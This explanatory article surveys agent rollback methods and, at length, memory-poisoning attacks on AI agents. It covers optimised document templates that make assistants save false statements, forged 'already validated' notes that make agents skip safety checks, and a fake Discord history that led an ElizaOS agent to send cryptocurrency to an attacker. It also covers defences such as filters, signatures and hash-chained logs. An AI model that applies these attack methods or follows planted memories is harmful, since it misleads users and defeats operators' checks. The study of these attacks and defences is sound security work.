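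Zheng and colleagues propose placing software between the agent and its tools to log every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally change, such as the reference and the time, and checks those that reflect intent, such as the recipient and the amount.

If the intent is the same, the software returns the recorded response without contacting the bank. The agent gets the receipt for the first $500 and moves on. If the intent is different, perhaps because the money is now going to someone else, the software blocks the call and shows the earlier entry. The agent can then proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch. This lets a user go back and try something else while preventing the agent from unknowingly repeating an action.

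The researchers did not evaluate an implementation, and acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or that an attacker could mislead it. Suppose the firm owes Bob $500 on each of two invoices. If the model mistakes the second payment for a repeat of the first, the agent gets the old receipt and marks both invoices as paid, although one is not. If the model mistakes a real repeat for a new payment, the agent may start a new branch and pay the same invoice twice.

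Comparing invoice numbers would avoid both errors without a model. Zheng and colleagues chose a model so that nobody has to specify the important fields for every tool. That seems a poor choice for payments, where few fields matter and mistakes are expensive, but it may be reasonable for a large collection of unfamiliar tools.

The log may also have no response to return if the crash came after the payment but before the bank replied. In that case, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, blocks automatic retries until there is enough evidence of what happened. It records outside effects but doesn't reverse them.

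### Restoring the files along with the agent

Sometimes an agent returns to an earlier checkpoint because its approach isn't working. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses the checkpoint itself. The software restores the conversation and the workspace files, and adds the agent's summary of what it learned from the failed attempt.

In one task, an agent had to repair an astronomy library and build a catalogue without changing six deliberately broken test files. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote all six. An agent that carried on made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. Restarting the task restored the originals but lost the repairs. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept its repairs and chose the right mode.

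The researchers tested the method with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, and then removed one part at a time.

| What the software did when the agent got stuck | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent carried on | 62.2 |
| Restored the conversation and files, and added the note | 87.8 |
| Restored only the files, and added the note | 65.9 |
| Restored the conversation and files, without the note | 51.2 |
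| Restored only the conversation, and added the note | 43.9 |

The last row most closely matches the bill-paying agent's situation. When the conversation was rolled back but the files were not, the agent did much worse than with no rollback at all. Any agent that restores its own state after changing something outside itself has the same mismatch.

The full method's advantage may be smaller in ordinary work, because the agent in these tasks learned after each failed submission which requirement it had missed, and that helped it decide when to go back. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate rose only from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent.

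AgentRewind can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. It doesn't repeat the ones made before the checkpoint, because it restores that part of the run from its log. But the agent may repeat anything it did after the checkpoint, unless its note mentions the action.

The drop without the note suggests that agents often repeat the same mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. According to this analysis, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

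### Cancelling actions or holding them back

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

One method is to follow an action with another that cancels it. Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced this for long database transactions in 1987 and called the sequence of steps a saga. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to agents. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get the train, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. This may not fully restore the original state, because the airline can keep a cancellation fee.

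Chang and Geng tested their system on four planning problems, including a family dinner and a trip to a wedding, with models from early 2025. They describe the results case by case. The tests involved no real bookings, so the results concern how well the system revises a plan and give little evidence about how well it reverses outside effects.

The software in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) carries out reversible actions, such as refundable bookings, immediately and cancels them if the job fails. It holds back irreversible actions, such as emails and money transfers, until the whole group of related steps is ready to become final. Meanwhile, the agent gets a message that the action is queued. This applies the lesson of the output commit problem, because the software sends nothing irreversible while it may still need to roll back.

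In one test, the software had to stop an email from going out because the job behind it had failed or was out of date. Each method had 500 trials.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Two other methods matched Atomix's result but needed more custom code for the email tool. In a separate set of 500 trials, all the methods sent every email they should have.

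Holding actions back did not clearly help agents finish their work. In simulated customer service with a 30 per cent chance of a fault at each tool call, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 16 with checkpoint replay. Atomix's main benefit over checkpoints is preventing irreversible mistakes.

Delaying an action doesn't work if the agent needs its result, such as a bank's receipt, for the next step. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and Atomix can then only report what happened. Atomix also doesn't guarantee that actions take effect exactly once if it crashes.

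Someone also has to tell the software which actions are reversible. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's description mark it as read-only or destructive. But as *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out, these labels don't identify an action that would reverse the tool's effect, and under the standard, agents shouldn't rely on them unless they come from a trustworthy source. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately put the email tool in the wrong category, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 emails it should have stopped.

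## False memories planted by documents and web pages

In most of the cases so far, the agent's records went wrong by accident. Outsiders can also corrupt them deliberately, because agents build their memories partly from emails, web pages and shared files. Suppose the bill-paying agent reads an email falsely stating that the supplier behind invoice 17 has moved to a new bank account, and saves this to memory. When the supplier's next invoice arrives a month later, the agent looks up the account in its memory and sends the money to the person who wrote the email.

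Memory poisoning through documents and web pages builds on prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions that a model follows as though its user had given them. An ordinary injection works only while the text is in the model's context, but a planted memory persists into later sessions, where the model treats it as established background. The attacker has to succeed only once and doesn't need access to those later sessions.

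### Written, retrieved and used

A false statement does harm only after the agent or its harness writes it to memory, retrieves it in a later session, and then uses it. Researchers report a rate for each stage, and each rate has a different denominator.

With invented figures, suppose an attacker sends the email about the new account to 100 firms. The agents at 90 firms save it. When the next invoice arrives, only 18 of those 90 agents retrieve the entry, because the others find older entries about the supplier first. Nine of the 18 pay the new account, and the other nine ask their managers. The overall rate is the product of the three:

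0.90 (written) × 0.20 (retrieved, if written) × 0.50 (used, if retrieved) = 0.09

A paper on this attack could correctly report a success rate of 90, 50 or 9 per cent.

A false entry that rarely causes a wrong action can still do damage over time, because it stays in memory. If it has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a wrong action in each later task, the probability of at least one wrong action in 50 tasks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

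The email example resembles one from a real experiment. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, so that the agent later sends confidential messages to the attacker. The paper reports that, across five agents and four models, about 98 per cent of such attempts got into memory and the average activation rate was about 60 per cent.

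### Sleeper memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured all three stages. In its scenario, a user asks an assistant about a document to which someone has added a passage meant to make the assistant save a false statement about the user. The statement might be that the user prefers a certain brand or usually uploads finished files to a certain address. The researchers call this sleeper memory poisoning because the statement may have no effect until a related request comes up.

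The tests covered 700 combinations of a document and a false statement. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and other kinds of text. In 500 combinations, the false statement concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it would change how an agent uses its tools.

The added passage follows a reusable template. One model proposed versions of it, a second model explained why the unsuccessful ones had failed, and the first model revised them. The final template worked far better than an earlier method, which puts the false statement in a fake user review. On the 500 documents about preferences and beliefs, GPT-5.5 saved the statement 4.2 per cent of the time with the fake review and 99.8 per cent with the optimised template. An assistant's resistance to a simple attack is therefore weak evidence that its memory is safe.

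The table shows how often the optimised attack got the false statement into memory, as a percentage of all documents of that type.

| Model | Preferences and beliefs, model writes memory | Agent actions, model writes memory | Agent actions, separate manager writes memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
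| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

In the last column, a second model, the manager, decides what to save. It sees only the user's question and the assistant's answer, so it can store a false statement only if the answer includes it. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 as the assistant, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 27 per cent of the false statements as manager, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saved 76 per cent.

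For the later stages, the researchers started new sessions without the document. Their most widely quoted result is that planted memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of related tasks. Each model was tested on 100 of these tasks, with the planted memory already in the agent's context. When the task was unrelated to the memory, the range was 6 to 17 per cent.

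These figures assume that the first two stages have succeeded. When a model refused a direct request to save a statement, the researchers used a version that another model had saved. Some of Claude's tasks therefore contained memories that it might never have saved itself.

A separate analysis followed each attack from the document to the action. The table gives the results, in per cent, for agent tasks related to the planted memory. The analysis used one fixed version of the attack, and the write rates are lower than in the previous table for every model except Kimi K2.6.

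| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83 | 98 | 82 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 99 | 83 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 90 | 86 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 97 | 95 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 3 |

Claude's protection came almost entirely from rarely writing false statements to memory. It wrote only three of the 100, but later retrieved and acted on all three. For unrelated tasks, the overall rate was between 0 and 5 per cent for every model in the table.

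Statements designed to leak private data were among the hardest to plant, but agents acted on them more often than on any other kind once they were in memory. This is probably because an instruction about uploading files looks out of place in a news article but resembles an ordinary working habit in a memory file.

The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

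When an attack failed, the user often didn't find out. In some runs, GPT-5.5 and Kimi identified the suspicious passage in their private reasoning, saved nothing, and answered the question without mentioning it. Claude more often told the user about the passage. A user who gets no warning may keep the document and later give it to an agent that does save the statement.

### Agents that save and load memories freely

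Outside text can get into memory even if it never asks an agent to save anything. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four write channels:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to save something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems useful.
- Compaction condenses a session and stores the result.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

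They describe six classes of attack on these channels. They also built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In the table, "saved" is the percentage of attempts that reached memory, and "followed" is the percentage of saved entries that influenced the agent in a later session on a related subject.

| Attack | OpenClaw saved | OpenClaw followed | Hermes saved | Hermes followed |
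|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text tells the agent to save something | 18 | 44 | 43 | 86 |
| The text makes saving depend on a reply that the user is likely to give | 68 | 14 | 76 | 93 |
| The text repeats a claim so that compaction treats it as important | 45 | 11 | 85 | 70 |
| A false fact resembles the information that the agent should keep | 8 | 6 | 65 | 42 |
| A made-up account of a past success resembles the agent's own experience | 32 | 12 | 73 | 35 |
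| A task contains a harmful step that the agent saves as part of a skill | – | – | 58 | 62 |

OpenClaw has no channel for the last attack. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall rate of about 5 per cent for OpenClaw and 43 per cent for Hermes.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each agent uses its memory. Hermes has a broader policy on what to save and compacts its memory sooner. It also loads its saved memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent calls a search tool. The explanation is plausible, and it implies that settings meant to help an agent with long jobs also make it easier to poison. But because the agents differ in several ways, we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most.

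Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so the rates may not hold for other models. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers put the hostile text in a labelled block beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool.

### The same tasks with five memory systems

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares different memory systems on the same tasks. An agent works through a series of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, each in a new session. During the first task, one tool result contains text from an attacker, meant to change the agent's later behaviour. In the banking tasks, for instance, the attacker wants the agent to transfer $10 to a particular account. A model refined the text for each memory system beforehand, using a separate practice environment.

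The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent. The first three columns of figures come from series with one type of task. The last two come from series that mixed all four types, first with an empty memory and then with a memory that already held about 48 ordinary conversations.

| Memory system | Series in which memory stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Acted on it, mixed tasks | Acted on it, mixed tasks and a full memory |
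|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 46 | 14 | 0 |
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 44 | 8 | 5 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Graphiti stored the attacker's text every time but had the lowest rate of harmful actions on one type of task. It keeps a full account of each session, but its search returns only short facts extracted from that account. In one run the researchers inspected, the full account contained the attacker's text word for word, but none of the returned facts did. A test that only looked for the text in memory would have ranked Graphiti as the least safe of the five.

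Retrieving the planted text didn't always lead to harm. Before the researchers optimised the text, agents acted on it in only 14 to 24 per cent of the tasks in which they retrieved it. The rate also depended on the model. With Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the optimised text in every later task but acted on it in 15 per cent of them.

The planted text also spread within memory. After the agent obeyed it once, the log of that session could become a new entry containing the same instruction. In 63 per cent of the A-MEM sessions where the agent retrieved the optimised text, the text appeared in at least one entry that did not come from the original attack. An agent that finds the same claim in two entries may treat the second as confirmation, even though it is a copy of the first.

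With Memora, the agent acted on the planted text in only 5 per cent of later tasks, but it did so at least once in 45 per cent of the series. The low rates in the last column therefore don't mean that a full memory makes an agent safe, since a payment agent may cause harm with a single transfer prompted by planted text.

### When planted memories lose out

Early attacks on memory required more access than an email provides. AgentPoison (2024) put entries directly into an agent's memory store and activated them later with a trigger phrase. The same year, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside content could plant lasting false memories in ChatGPT. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs only ordinary questions to an agent that shares one memory among several users. Giving old entries less weight does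 little to stop MINJA, because the attacker can send those questions just before the victim uses the agent.

In earlier tests, the MINJA attack got false entries into an agent's memory in over 95 per cent of attempts and had an attack success rate above 70 per cent. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) suspected that the attack had been helped by the agent's nearly empty memory. They repeated it on an agent that looks up hospital records, using a false entry that tells the agent to use one patient's records when somebody asks about another patient.

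With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers added six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the success rate fell to 7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and zero with Llama. The agent retrieved only three entries per question, and the legitimate ones usually took those places or gave the model a correct example to follow. When the agent retrieved ten entries, the success rate rose to 38 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 27 per cent with Llama.

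This was a small test with one pair of patients and two older models, and the attacker was a user of the system. Pulipaka and colleagues found that existing memories gave less protection against planted documents. For most models, they made little difference to whether a false statement was stored. Even with 40 to 60 memories in the store, a search that returned only five of them included the planted one for at least 90 per cent of related requests.

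The two results probably differ because of how well the false entry matched the request. In the hospital test, the false entry contained a second patient's number, which made it less similar to the question than the true entries were. An attacker who can guess the likely requests can word the false memory to match them. The false memory can also make the agent discount true ones. If the bill-paying agent believes the planted message that a supplier's account has changed, it will treat years of records of payments to the old account as out of date rather than as evidence against the change.

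Reading the true value from a tool can also help an agent resist a false memory. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, this was enough for three of the four small models until the researchers made the stale note more plausible, which an attacker would try to do. But for many planted memories, no tool could supply the truth. If the false entry is about what the user prefers, the agent can check it only by asking the user.

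### Filters on what enters memory

The obvious defence is to inspect text before storing it. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark, includes three typical filters. A keyword filter checks for phrases common in injection attacks, a model admits or rejects each candidate entry, and a sanitiser can also store a cleaned-up version.

Such filters work best against text that looks like an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defences on their benchmark. The best, PromptArmor, detected 68 per cent of the attacks and flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts. It detected 84 per cent of attacks with visible signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43 per cent of those that resembled ordinary information. CommandSans detected 52 per cent of all attacks but flagged 45 per cent of harmless texts. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks didn't improve it.

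*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested planted text that contains no instructions. The memory already held a true fact, such as the number of a user's playlists, and the attack added short conversations that gave a wrong number. These conversations made up 1.2 per cent of the stored text, and the share of questions that the system answered correctly fell from 85 to 30 per cent. A filter that had caught 83 per cent of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false conversations. Karunanidhi works for the company that makes this memory software, but bias in the product's favour is unlikely to explain such a poor result.

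A better filter of the same kind probably wouldn't solve this. To detect that 15 playlists is wrong, the filter would need the right number from a source other than the text. The new entry is what Lampson calls a hint, so the agent needs to compare it with the truth rather than just read it more carefully.

Another defence is to warn the model not to save anything from documents. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the effect of a short warning depended on the model. It cut the rate at which Gemini saved false preferences and beliefs from 88.6 per cent to zero, and Claude's rate from 64.2 to 21.0 per cent, but it barely helped the other four models, and GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6 per cent. A warning optimised with software reduced Kimi's rate from 95.0 to 6.2 per cent, but the rate rose to 64.6 per cent when the researchers adapted the attack to the warning. Combining the short warning with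 markers around all outside text kept Kimi's rate at about 3 per cent against both the original and adapted attacks, but DeepSeek still saved 56 to 68 per cent. The optimised warning and the combination each brought Claude and Gemini close to zero. A developer who changes the model therefore has to test the defence again.

Results also depend on how the filter judges trust. Sunil and colleagues scored each candidate entry based partly on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, including 54 from the attacker. A second check at retrieval used the same scores, so it would not have removed any of the attacker's entries.

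Another experiment, in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), used an attacker who did not know which defence was in place. Two filters on tool results still left the rate of adversarial use at 51 to 63 per cent.

Torres and colleagues combine a policy on what the agent saves with a second screen on what it retrieves. They report that this sharply reduced successful attacks without making the agent much less useful. Yang and colleagues tested no defences in *MemoryDojo*, so there is no comparable measurement across its five memory systems.

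Most text that an agent reads is harmless, and a filter can discard some of it by mistake. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on long everyday conversations that contained no attacks. A model that screened each message before storage blocked only 0.4 per cent of messages. A model that judged memories at retrieval dropped 2.2 per cent, but because each question draws on several memories, 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one. An audit of 50 dropped memories found a good reason for dropping only two. The model at retrieval had less information, since it received a short stored statement without the conversation it came from.

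None of the four defences measurably reduced the accuracy of the answers, though the test was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points. Running all four used 4.5 per cent more tokens. That small increase is worthwhile if the defences stop attacks, but Bhowmik didn't test whether they do.

Filters can do much more harm when useful information comes from outsiders. Karunanidhi found that ranking memories by source recovered much of the lost accuracy in one test, but when the correct answers also came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4 per cent. The bill-paying agent has this problem with suppliers' emails, because if it ignores them all, it will miss genuine changes of account.

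The harness can let the agent save the new account number but block the first payment to it until somebody has called the supplier on a number from an old contract. The harness then doesn't need to judge the email, so this works even if the false memory passes every filter, as long as the attacker can't also change the contract. The rule protects only the actions it covers, and requiring a phone call before each product recommendation would be impractical.

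### Companies that plant recommendations

Outside the laboratory, companies have tried to influence agents' recommendations. Microsoft (2026) reported finding about 50 different prompts for this purpose, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links from email traffic. The companies were real businesses in finance, health, legal services and other industries, and one sold security products. Free tools for website owners had made the method easy to copy.

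The prompts were in links behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a message already filled in. The message contained requests to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

Unlike in the document attacks, the assistant receives the text as a message from its user, so a rule against saving anything from outside documents doesn't apply. A label showing that the request came from the user's account would be correct but misleading, because the user clicked a button for a summary and may never have read the rest of the message.

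Microsoft counted attempts, but its post does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed. According to Microsoft, results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The post's story of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. The search also covered only links in email traffic, so it could have missed website buttons whose links nobody had emailed.

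Microsoft advises users to check where such a link leads before clicking it, and to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Reviewing memories works for an entry that names an unfamiliar company, but is less reliable for a statement the user could have made, as many of the false memories in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment were.

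## Forged records of an agent's own reasoning, and proof of origin

Suppose the bill-paying agent must call a supplier before it first pays a new bank account, and it checks its notes to see whether the call is still due. An attacker who can write to those notes can make the agent skip the call by adding the line "Called the supplier on 3 March, new account confirmed", without having to argue for the new account.

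The line contains no instruction, and it describes work that normally only the agent would record. Agents rely on such notes because a memory is much less useful if they have to repeat every finished step. But an attacker can imitate the agent's style as easily as a supplier's, so an entry deserves extra trust only if something other than its wording connects it to the agent.

### Forged notes about finished checks

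Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested this kind of forgery on an agent that imports patients' records into a clinical database. The agent should validate the records before importing them. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker adds three notes in the style of the agent's own decision log. They state that an earlier system has already validated records from this source, and they avoid suspicious words such as "skip".
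2. The attacker adds notes in ten further rounds, each citing the growing number of earlier runs as a precedent.
3. When a real import request arrives, the agent retrieves the notes and imports the records without validating them.

The attacker needs write access to the memory, perhaps through a compromised plugin, a store shared with other agents, or a job at the company. The attacker can't change the model or its standing instructions or watch it work, but knows the publicly documented format of the entries. The attacker can therefore label each forged note "agent" in the source field and "verified" in the trust level field.

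The attack counted as successful only if the agent acted carefully with an empty memory and unsafely with the forged notes. It succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o-mini, it also made a question-answering agent skip its research in 52 per cent of trials and a shopping agent skip its product comparison in 48 per cent. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rates to competing evidence, because those two agents could see search results or product listings when they decided.

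The study compares forged reasoning with planted facts qualitatively but not by success rate, because the attacks need different access and define success differently. It also has no trials in which the same claim appeared to come from someone other than the agent. The results therefore show that forged reasoning works, but not that it works better than planted facts or that it works because the agent appears to have written it.

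The researchers built a defence, SENTINEL, which scores new notes on five signs of forgery, such as stock phrases and implausibly perfect track records. It cut the attacks' success rates to between 0 and 6 per cent and rejected none of 326 genuine notes. However, in a preliminary test it gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the signs and paraphrased the notes.

In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) automated the paraphrasing by giving a language model the list of signs and asking it to write notes that avoided them. Its first batch of eight notes contained at least one that worked against each of three target models. A typical example was "Source X01 has been processed previously", which a filter can hardly reject without also rejecting genuine notes. In their reproduction, SENTINEL already blocked about a third of legitimate shortcuts, because real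 audit notes use the same vocabulary.

### Altered history in ElizaOS

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of apparent authorship. It examines ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade and transfer cryptocurrency. Bots built with ElizaOS managed over $25 million in assets.

In the main demonstration, the attacker sent the agent a message on the chat service Discord. The message contained a made-up conversation history, including instructions about where to send money, and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but ElizaOS stored the whole message. When a user on the social network X later asked the agent for a transfer, the agent retrieved the fake history and sent the money to the attacker. The researchers used a test network, so nobody lost real money.

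The damage spread from Discord to X because ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and applications. Anyone who could talk to the agent could add to the history it used for everyone else. The victim couldn't have found the problem by rereading their own conversation, which was genuine. A separate memory for each user would have confined the fake history to the attacker's own sessions, but it would also have prevented the agent from using what it learned from one user to help another.

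Patlan and colleagues also built a benchmark that presents the same core instruction either inside a tool's output or as a retrieved summary of the agent's past plans and actions. The memory version succeeded more often with all four models. For the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the success rate was near zero when the instruction was in a tool's output and 55.1 per cent when it was in memory. This suggests that models trust text more when it looks like their own history. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the memory text appeared beside the user's request, and the tool version had a more insistent introduction that may have made stronger models more likely to reject the instruction.

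Standing instructions to be careful, or to ask for confirmation before a payment, helped much less against false memories than against hostile tool output. Training a Qwen model on examples that included false memories worked better, reducing the attack's success rate on simple tasks from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent. But the training examples resembled the test, so an attacker with a different approach might succeed more often.

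The two studies disagree on whether more capable models are safer. Rahman and Kim's reworded notes fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about 98 per cent of the time but Llama-3.1-8B only 44 per cent, apparently because the smaller model often missed what the notes implied. They conclude that the threat grows with capability. Three models from 2024 are limited evidence for that, and in Patlan and colleagues' tests the more capable models resisted better.

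### Signed entries

Wording is a poor guide to who wrote an entry, so engineers record where the entry came from and how it was made (its provenance), and protect that record against tampering. The simplest protection is a signature, a short code that the harness computes from the entry's text and a secret key and stores with the entry. If someone breaks into the memory database and adds "new account confirmed", they can't produce the matching code without the key, so the harness discards the line. It also discards a genuine entry that someone has edited, because the text no longer matches the code.

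*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) measured this with questions about a fictional company's policies. Without signatures, false entries written directly to the database changed the agent's answers in 93 to 100 per cent of cases; with signatures, they never did. The agent answered 90 per cent of ordinary questions correctly with or without signatures.

Signatures would therefore have stopped another of Patlan and colleagues' attacks, in which they edited an agent's database directly. Signatures wouldn't have stopped the Discord attack, because ElizaOS stored that message itself. A signature that also covered the sender's name could have helped by showing that the supposed conversation was a single message from one Discord user.

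### Chained logs and append-only storage

Signing each entry separately doesn't reveal whether any are missing. Suppose the agent's log contains "Called the supplier", "Supplier denies changing its account" and "Payment on hold", each with a valid signature. If an attacker deletes the second and third entries, the log still looks fine because the remaining signature is valid.

A hash-chained log links each entry to the one before. In Rahman and Kim's version, the code for entry *i* is

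mᵢ = HMACₖ(entryᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

where HMAC is a standard method for computing such codes and *k* is the secret key. The code for "Payment on hold" depends on the code for the supplier's denial, which depends on the code for the call. If the attacker removes or changes the denial, the next code no longer matches. But cutting off the end of the log leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, so somebody must keep a copy of the latest code elsewhere.

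A chain reveals tampering but can't restore what the attacker removed. To preserve those entries, the harness can send each one to append-only storage, such as a server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. The agent must have no other access to this storage, or an attacker who takes over the agent can erase the evidence. With this setup, the firm could still read the supplier's denial even if the attacker wiped the agent's notes.

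People sometimes have good reasons to delete an entry. In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a deletion adds a marker to the log naming the removed entry and the reason, and the proof that the entry existed remains. These methods protect the log's history, but an attacker who can get the agent to write a new false entry doesn't need to alter the old ones.

### Authentic but false

A valid signature shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the entry is true. If the agent believes a false claim on a web page that the supplier has a new account, it records the claim in good faith, and the harness signs it.

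An attacker who controls an authorised writer, such as a plugin, also gets valid signatures. Rahman and Kim tested this case on three simulated agents. The table gives their results for GPT-4o as percentages. The last column shows how often the agent could still skip a check that had really taken place.

| Defence | Obvious forgeries succeed | Reworded forgeries succeed | Legitimate shortcuts kept |
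|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SENTINEL | 0 | 99 | 67 |
| Rejecting unusual entries | 78 | 85 | 100 |
| Signatures | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Always repeating the check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log of checks that ran | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The signature defence accepted entries from any authorised writer. A stricter version could give the plugin its own key, so that the plugin's notes would not be accepted as the agent's. That would stop this forgery, but it would not stop the agent from recording a false statement it had come to believe.

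The last row shows Rahman and Kim's own method. The code that carries out a safety check also adds an entry to a hash-chained log, and nothing else can write to that log. When the agent tries to skip a check because its notes record the check as done, the software looks for a matching entry about the same subject. If it finds none, the check runs. An attacker cannot create such an entry by rewording the notes. With 1,000 entries in the log, the lookup took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to the model.

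This protects only the decisions that someone has connected to the log, and it fails if the attacker gets the key. A check also counts forever unless the developer adds an expiry date, even if the data have since changed. The design as described logs the action and its subject but not the result. If the bill-paying agent called the supplier, the entry would look the same whether the supplier confirmed the new account or denied it. A developer should record the result as well, but even then the log would prove only what the person on the phone answered.

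### Comparing entries with one another

Even when a false entry has a valid signature, the agent might notice that the entry conflicts with the rest of its memory. A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, looks for such conflicts. In Karamchandani and colleagues' tests, the attack still succeeded every time against the hospital agent, and A-MemGuard lowered the success rates for the other two agents only to 46 and 38 per cent. The attacker had added so many matching notes that the forgeries were the majority.

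Sharma got a much better result, with only 3.8 per cent of attacks succeeding against a defence in the style of A-MemGuard. That test used one false entry in a store with 20 true ones. It also compared the agent's answer with the model's answer without memory, and the questions were about a fictional company that the model knew nothing about. That check would presumably also reject true entries about the company.

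Sharma's own method limits the influence of each entry. The software retrieves 20 signed entries, picks five at random and has the agent answer from those. It repeats this five times and takes the majority verdict. If one of the 20 entries is false, the chance that it is in a given sample is 5/20, or 0.25. The false answer can win only if the entry is in at least three of the five samples, which has a probability of

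10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The measured rate was 8.0 per cent, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries. With ten true entries and three false ones, about 80 per cent of samples contain a false entry, and 92.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. The method requires five answers instead of one, and it reduced the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90 to 85 per cent. It also relies on a second model to classify each answer as correct, malicious or neither, which is harder outside a test with known answers.

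Counting matching entries makes sense only if they are independent, and it takes their provenance to show whether they all came from one email.

### Source labels that follow a fact

A source label records where the information in an entry came from, even if the agent wrote the entry. When the bill-paying agent summarises the email about the new account, its summary gets the label "from an outside email". Months later, the harness can let the agent mention the new account in a report but block payments to it until the user confirms. Unlike a signature, the label stops an outsider's claim from gaining the agent's authority when the deceived agent records it.

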